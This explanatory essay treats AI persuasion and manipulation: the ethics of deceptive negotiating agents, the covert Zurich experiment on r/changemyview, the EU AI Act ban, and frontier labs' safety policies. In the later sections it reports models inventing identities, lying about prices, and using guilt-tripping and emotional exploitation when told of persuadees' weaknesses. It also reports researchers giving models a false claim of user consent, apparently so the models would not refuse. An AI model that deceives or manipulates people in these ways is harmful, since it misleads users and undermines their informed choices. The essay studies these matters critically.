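The poker comparison also doesn't cover everything some agents do. Poker players may bluff about their cards, but marking the cards is cheating. A seller's lie about their lowest price resembles a bluff, because buyers know that sellers like to conceal this number. Inventing a rival customer or a safety certificate goes further, because it misinforms the buyer about things outside the negotiation. Language models that haggle over price may rely on such inventions.

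### Lying to a character

The same accounts produce a very different result when the person is the persuader. In *A Tough Sell*, the player lies to Snow White in order to kill her. Doing this to a person would be wrong on almost any view. But the program stores Snow White's trust as a single number, and nobody loses money, autonomy or anything else when it rises. The player also does not treat a person as a thing, since Snow White is not a person.

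One could reach the same answer without settling whether a character can really be deceived. Noggle discusses the view that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that some settings cancel it. On this view, misdirection in sport and games is not wrong at all, rather than a small wrong outweighed by the fun, because the players have accepted it as part of the activity. *A Tough Sell* goes further by making deception the way to win.

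The remaining question is how the game affects the player. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in influencing others, which involves poor judgement about how, when and whom to influence. Playing the evil queen need not encourage this vice. A player who enjoys deceiving Snow White but would never treat a friend that way shows good judgement about where deception belongs. There would be reason for concern if a player found it easier to lie to people after hours of practice.

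No experiment described so far tests whether deceiving a character makes people more deceptive afterwards. In the closest one, by Mell, Lucas and colleagues, people became less willing to authorise deception after bargaining with a fair agent. This suggests that a short encounter can change what people say they would allow, but the experiment varied how the agent treated people, not how much they lied to it.

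People who had practised with Rehearsal used fewer threats in a later argument with a human. If this is evidence that good habits carry over from practice, bad habits may carry over too. The risk is probably greater in a training exercise than in a comic fairy tale, because trainees are supposed to apply the lessons elsewhere. The automated tutor for the virtual doctor treated an honest admission of a conflicting goal as an error. A trainee could conclude that it is generally better to conceal such goals, while a player of *A Tough Sell* is unlikely to conclude that poisoning people is acceptable.

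The answer also changes when the agent acts for a real person. Someone who lies to a shop's chatbot to get a refund may not wrong the chatbot, but does take money from its owner. The employees who talked Claudius into discounts had the excuse that their company was running the shop as an experiment, but a customer who did the same to an ordinary shop would not have that excuse.

### Four agents compared

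Four examples show where these views differ. The training character is a virtual doctor who becomes angry and refuses to cooperate until the trainee offers something useful. The debunking bot says it is an AI and tries to correct a conspiracy belief with accurate facts. The political bot is an everyday assistant that adds brief, accurate arguments for a policy without revealing that its owner wants to promote that policy. The sales agent gives a false lowest price.

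| Test | Training character | Open debunking bot | Covert political bot | Bluffing sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hide its influence? | Only if it hides what it rewards | No | Yes | Yes, about its real limit |
| Does it trick the person? | Only within the exercise | No | Yes, about its purpose | Yes, if the customer believes it |
| Does it apply pressure? | Yes, as part of the exercise | Only if it will not stop | No | Only if it adds something like a false deadline |
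| Is the influence careless? | No, if it helps trainees see why an approach works | Depends on why its designers chose facts | Yes, if its owner cares only about winning support | Yes |
| Does it give true reasons that people can inspect? | Often not, but the trainee knows it is fiction | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Does its owner gain worrying power? | Little | Possibly, if it serves millions | Yes, if many people use it | Some, over inexperienced customers |

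The political bot is the hardest case for the permissive view. Its arguments are accurate, and the user can read each one and reject it. If respect for autonomy requires only this, the bot has done nothing wrong. But the user thinks the assistant mentioned the policy because it was relevant to their question, and would probably judge the remark differently if they knew the owner's aim. A defender of the permissive view can say that people need to know this aim to inspect the reasons properly. That seems more plausible than accepting what the bot does, but it means truth and relevance are not enough.

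Many people in the field experiment's hidden-persuasion group never saw the bot's argument, so it could not have manipulated them on any account of manipulation. But the bot's limited success does not settle whether its owner acted manipulatively. On Klenk's account, an owner can do so even if the attempt fails, as the car salesman does when the buyer sees through him.

Most of the accounts find nothing wrong with the debunking bot. The main remaining objection concerns power, because somebody has to decide which beliefs count as conspiracy theories, and a mistake could reach everyone who uses the bot. Openness does not distinguish the debunking bot from a harmful one, which could also announce that it is a chatbot and that it will argue for a conspiracy theory. The harmful bot would still trick people if it presented carefully selected facts without their context, because this would direct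 their attention away from the facts that matter.

Whether it is wrong for the sales agent to lie about its lowest price depends on the customer. The same lie could be an acceptable bluff to a professional buyer and a deception to someone buying their first bicycle. A human seller can sometimes tell these customers apart, but an agent that gives everyone the same false price doesn't try to. Its designer could avoid the problem by having it decline to reveal its lowest price.

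The virtual doctor puts the most obvious pressure on people but is also the easiest to defend. The trainee came to practise with somebody difficult, and a doctor who gave in at once would be useless. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship fits this case well. A company that used the same anger to stop a customer from cancelling a subscription could not defend it this way, because the customer had not come to practise.

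## Consent, disclosure and the rules on persuasive agents

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used dozens of accounts to post comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The moderators made this public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them. The forum's users had chosen to debate with each other, whereas a customer who haggles with a shop's chatbot has at least chosen to haggle with a machine.

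### The experiment on r/changemyview

The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The models invented identities for the accounts, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports. The models also tailored arguments to what users had posted on Reddit. In a discussion of sexual assault, a survivor's account is evidence, so inventing one misinforms readers about the subject as well as about who is speaking.

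In their defence, the researchers had approval from the university's ethics committee. They also said that people had reviewed the comments before posting to keep out anything harmful or unethical. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the programmer Willison, acknowledges this point despite severely criticising the experiment. In a draft of their findings, the researchers reported that no user had raised the suspicion that AI was writing the comments, and argued that networks of such accounts could therefore blend into online communities. That danger is worth knowing about. But according to iAfrica, their instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Whoever wrote this presumably expected that the models might otherwise refuse the task.

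The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and filed a complaint with the university. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that they said it broke several forum rules, including those against undisclosed AI and automated accounts, and demanded that the results stay unpublished. The university stood by its approval but said that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

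The draft also reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. This is weak evidence that the models argued better than people can. Other commenters may have put in little effort and had no reason to study a stranger's posting history, and the invented identities may have contributed to the difference.

### What participants in other trials agreed to

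Researchers often hide something from the people they study. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether a debater or a language model was writing to them, and Velez and colleagues did not tell participants that the chatbot would argue for or against basic income. But the participants knew they were in a study, had agreed to take part and could leave. Costello and colleagues also debriefed participants to correct the model's false claims, and checked that the correction had worked.

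The people on r/changemyview had no such choice, and the moderators heard about the experiment only after it was over. Debriefing a forum is also much harder than debriefing a participant, because nobody knows who read a false story about an assault, and a post by the moderators cannot reach all of those readers.

If people behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine, that justifies hiding which comments came from a model, but not hiding the study. The researchers could have asked the moderators to announce that, for some months, volunteers might receive replies from undisclosed AI accounts. Volunteers would have been more suspicious than ordinary users, making the results less realistic, but the eight-week experiment with the political chatbot shows that researchers can study covert persuasion in everyday use among people who have joined a study. The researchers could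 also have tested the model's arguments without having it pose as a survivor of assault.

### What the European ban covers

Unlike universities, which are bound by research rules, companies do not need an ethics committee's approval to persuade people covertly. In the European Union, however, they must comply with the AI Act, which bans some AI manipulation. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it two days later, but Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that they are not binding. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

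The ban applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, so it can cover both the developer of a chatbot and the shop that deploys it. The system must also meet all of the following conditions.

**Technique.** The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A subliminal technique works without people being aware of it, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative one influences people in a way that undermines their autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or weakness, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission's guidelines include systems that learn such techniques from their training data or because the techniques are rewarded in training. The ban therefore covers Noggle's algorithm, which learns to make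 users feel guilty without anyone planning it.

The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A chatbot's occasional factual errors may not count as deception if its provider has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

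The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, which the Commission takes to mean a substantial influence. As in consumer law, authorities usually consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but they can consider a particular person's response if the system tailors its messages to individuals.

**Impaired decision.** The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. To be informed, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits, and how the system might affect their behaviour. The Commission also cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, so paltering is not automatically lawful.

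The decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

The last condition narrows the ban considerably. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because users suffer only temporary discomfort and their health improves. El-Sayed and colleagues would still have reason to object to the process, because the technique bypasses the smoker's judgement even if it improves their health. The Commission also exempts security training that sends people fake phishing messages without warning. A virtual doctor who loses his temper with a trainee should be exempt for the same reason.

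### A hard bargainer and a hidden campaigner

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge what they are told. The Commission also accepts that ordinary advertising is not inherently manipulative. An agent that starts with a high price, concedes slowly and refuses to reveal its lowest price uses none of the banned techniques, even if it is unpleasant to deal with.

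The harder cases are the sales agent that lies about its lowest price and the assistant that secretly promotes its owner's policy. No court decision settles either of them here, so the table gives only a likely reading of the guidelines:

| Condition | Sales agent with a false lowest price | Assistant with a hidden political aim |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive | Probably manipulative, because it hides its aim |
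| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if the customer pays more as a result | Doubtful if opinions barely move |
| Impaired decision | Arguable, since the customer can still compare prices elsewhere | Arguable, since the user can judge the argument but not the motive behind it |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for a bicycle, possible for a mortgage | Hard to show for any one user |

In the earlier example, the false price cost an inexperienced buyer $150. If 10,000 people bought bicycles this way, they would lose $1.5 million in total. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it says the effect on each individual must also be significant, so causing many small losses is probably not a violation. EU consumer law suits this case better because it prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and it does not require significant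 harm.

The ban is harder to apply to the political assistant. The Commission counts interference with forming opinions as a possible impairment, and an owner who aims at a large effect might meet the condition on distortion even without achieving that effect. But voting differently is not in itself a physical, psychological or financial harm, and the Commission mentions damage to society mainly as something that can compound those harms. So although the ban is meant to protect autonomy, it is least certain to apply when the main complaint is about autonomy and nobody has lost money or become ill. The EU's separate transparency rules for political advertising may be a better tool against a hidden campaign.

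### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the system persuades anybody or causes any harm. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date.

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. People who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable under the law. The law would probably not have covered the accounts on r/changemyview, even when they argued with Californians, because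 they were not selling anything and were mostly not trying to influence a vote.

The disclosure duties in both laws concern whether an agent is an AI, and neither requires it to reveal what its owner wants. A sales agent can announce that it is an AI and then lie about its lowest price. The chatbot that argued about basic income never pretended to be human, but its users did not know about its hidden instruction.

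Disclosure, which is meant to protect people, may even make them easier to persuade if they generally argue back less against an AI, as they did in the experiments that Tomaino describes. The study that Dolan reports found no such difference, but there is little reason to expect the words "I am an AI" to put people on their guard.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning about models seemed to help, but telling people which side the model would take had no measurable additional effect. A notice that names the owner's aim may therefore do little to make people more resistant. It would still let them take that aim into account, which Susser and colleagues think they must be able to do.

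The evidence that a bare label reduces persuasion is poor, but disclosure has other purposes. An account that has to identify itself as a machine can't pose as an assault survivor, and people who don't want to discuss abortion or their savings with a program can leave. The Commission mainly presents labels as a way to reduce deception, and acknowledges that some deceptive techniques may still work on people who have seen the notice. A shop could say, "This assistant is an AI that bargains for the seller." That gives a novice useful information about the negotiation, even if it doesn't get them a better price.

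### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety policies

The companies that develop the most capable models also publish policies on which dangers they test for before release. Google DeepMind added manipulation to the dangers it tests for in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a "critical capability level" as a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. A model reaches this level for harmful manipulation if somebody could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

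An ordinary persuasive chatbot falls far below this threshold. A model that shifts opinions on a British policy by 13 points would not reach it unless somebody could use that ability to do great damage. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, including biological ones. It also introduces lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, but does not yet have one for manipulation.

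If a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it to the public only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgment, Google considers what other public models can already do. If rivals offer equally manipulative models with few safeguards, it can conclude that another one adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if several companies reasoned this way, each could justify its own release by pointing to the others.

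In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) restricts tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

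OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion is clearly measurable, as the experiments described earlier show. It seems most likely to fail the last criterion, since most changes of opinion fade and corrections can reverse them. But a belief that lasts only a week can still affect an election or lead someone to lose their savings, and those effects can be permanent.

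The blogger thezvi criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that persuasion had not even become one of the framework's "research categories", which are for risks that do not yet meet the criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more cautious, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

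Regulation has since led OpenAI to address the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It has tiers describing increasingly dangerous models for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing models beforehand.

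A good argument for monitoring is that influence operations have mostly failed because they could not find an audience, and no test of a model can show whether its user has one. Monitoring can also catch a network of accounts that uses the same model. But it starts only after people are exposed to the model, and it works best against campaigns that look unusual. A shop that lies about its prices, or an assistant that adds a political remark to one conversation in 30, could easily look like ordinary use of the model.

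OpenAI may change its Preparedness Framework again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 version. The reasons for the revision concern hacking, so they give no indication that persuasion will return to the tracked risks.

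### Will a model refuse, and what does it do if it agrees?

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models will take on unethical persuasion tasks and how they behave if they do, which a company needs to know if it wants to prevent manipulation. OpenAI's o1 wrote the tasks, such as financial scams and spreading misinformation, and people discarded the implausible ones, leaving 472. In each task, one language model tried to persuade another for up to 15 turns and could repeat its request after a refusal. The persuader had a goal and some facts that the other model could not see, such as the real quality of a product.

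Of the eight models tested as persuaders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks and Mistral-7B accepted most of them. When a model accepted a task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation on each of 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The tactics included guilt-tripping, threats and exploiting weaknesses. Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common. Human checkers found that the judge was right 92.6 per cent of the time.

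Claude refused more tasks than any other model, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusing harmful tasks does not predict how ethically a model behaves once it agrees to persuade. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, and Claude's were a small and perhaps unusual selection that might have invited more deception than the average task. Claude also judged its own conversations.

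Another 100 tasks had harmless goals, which partly avoids the first problem because models had little reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues gave the simulated persuadees personalities, such as anxious, gullible or emotionally sensitive, and told the persuader about them in only some of the conversations. Telling Claude about these weaknesses raised its score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 and for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. The score for emotional appeals from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.47 to 1.07. Pressure on GPT-4o, such as a deadline or a penalty for failure, had a smaller effect, raising its average score across all tactics from 0.24 to 0.29.

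A user who asks for help with a harmless goal could therefore get a manipulative agent without requesting one. Refusal tests would miss this because the request itself is harmless. The results do not show how well these tactics work on people, since the persuadees were copies of GPT-4o instructed to be vulnerable in particular ways. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, though Costello and colleagues' experiments showed that newer ones still differ widely in what they refuse.

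Google DeepMind has since run tests with human participants. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants made simulated investments and others chose between dietary supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model instructed to manipulate them, or a model given a goal but no explicit instruction to manipulate them.

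The team measured efficacy (how far a model changed beliefs and behaviour) separately from propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics). A model might use many tactics without success, or succeed with only a few. Models used the most tactics when told to manipulate. They had the least success on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another, so a model that passes a test about vitamins could still be dangerous as a financial adviser.

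These studies also raised a problem of consent because they deliberately exposed people to manipulation. The researchers used simulated investments and debriefed everyone at the end. King cautions that behaviour in such a setting may not predict what people do elsewhere, and that using real savings would be more realistic but could harm participants. The company is now considering how to test ethically whether models can manipulate people about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.
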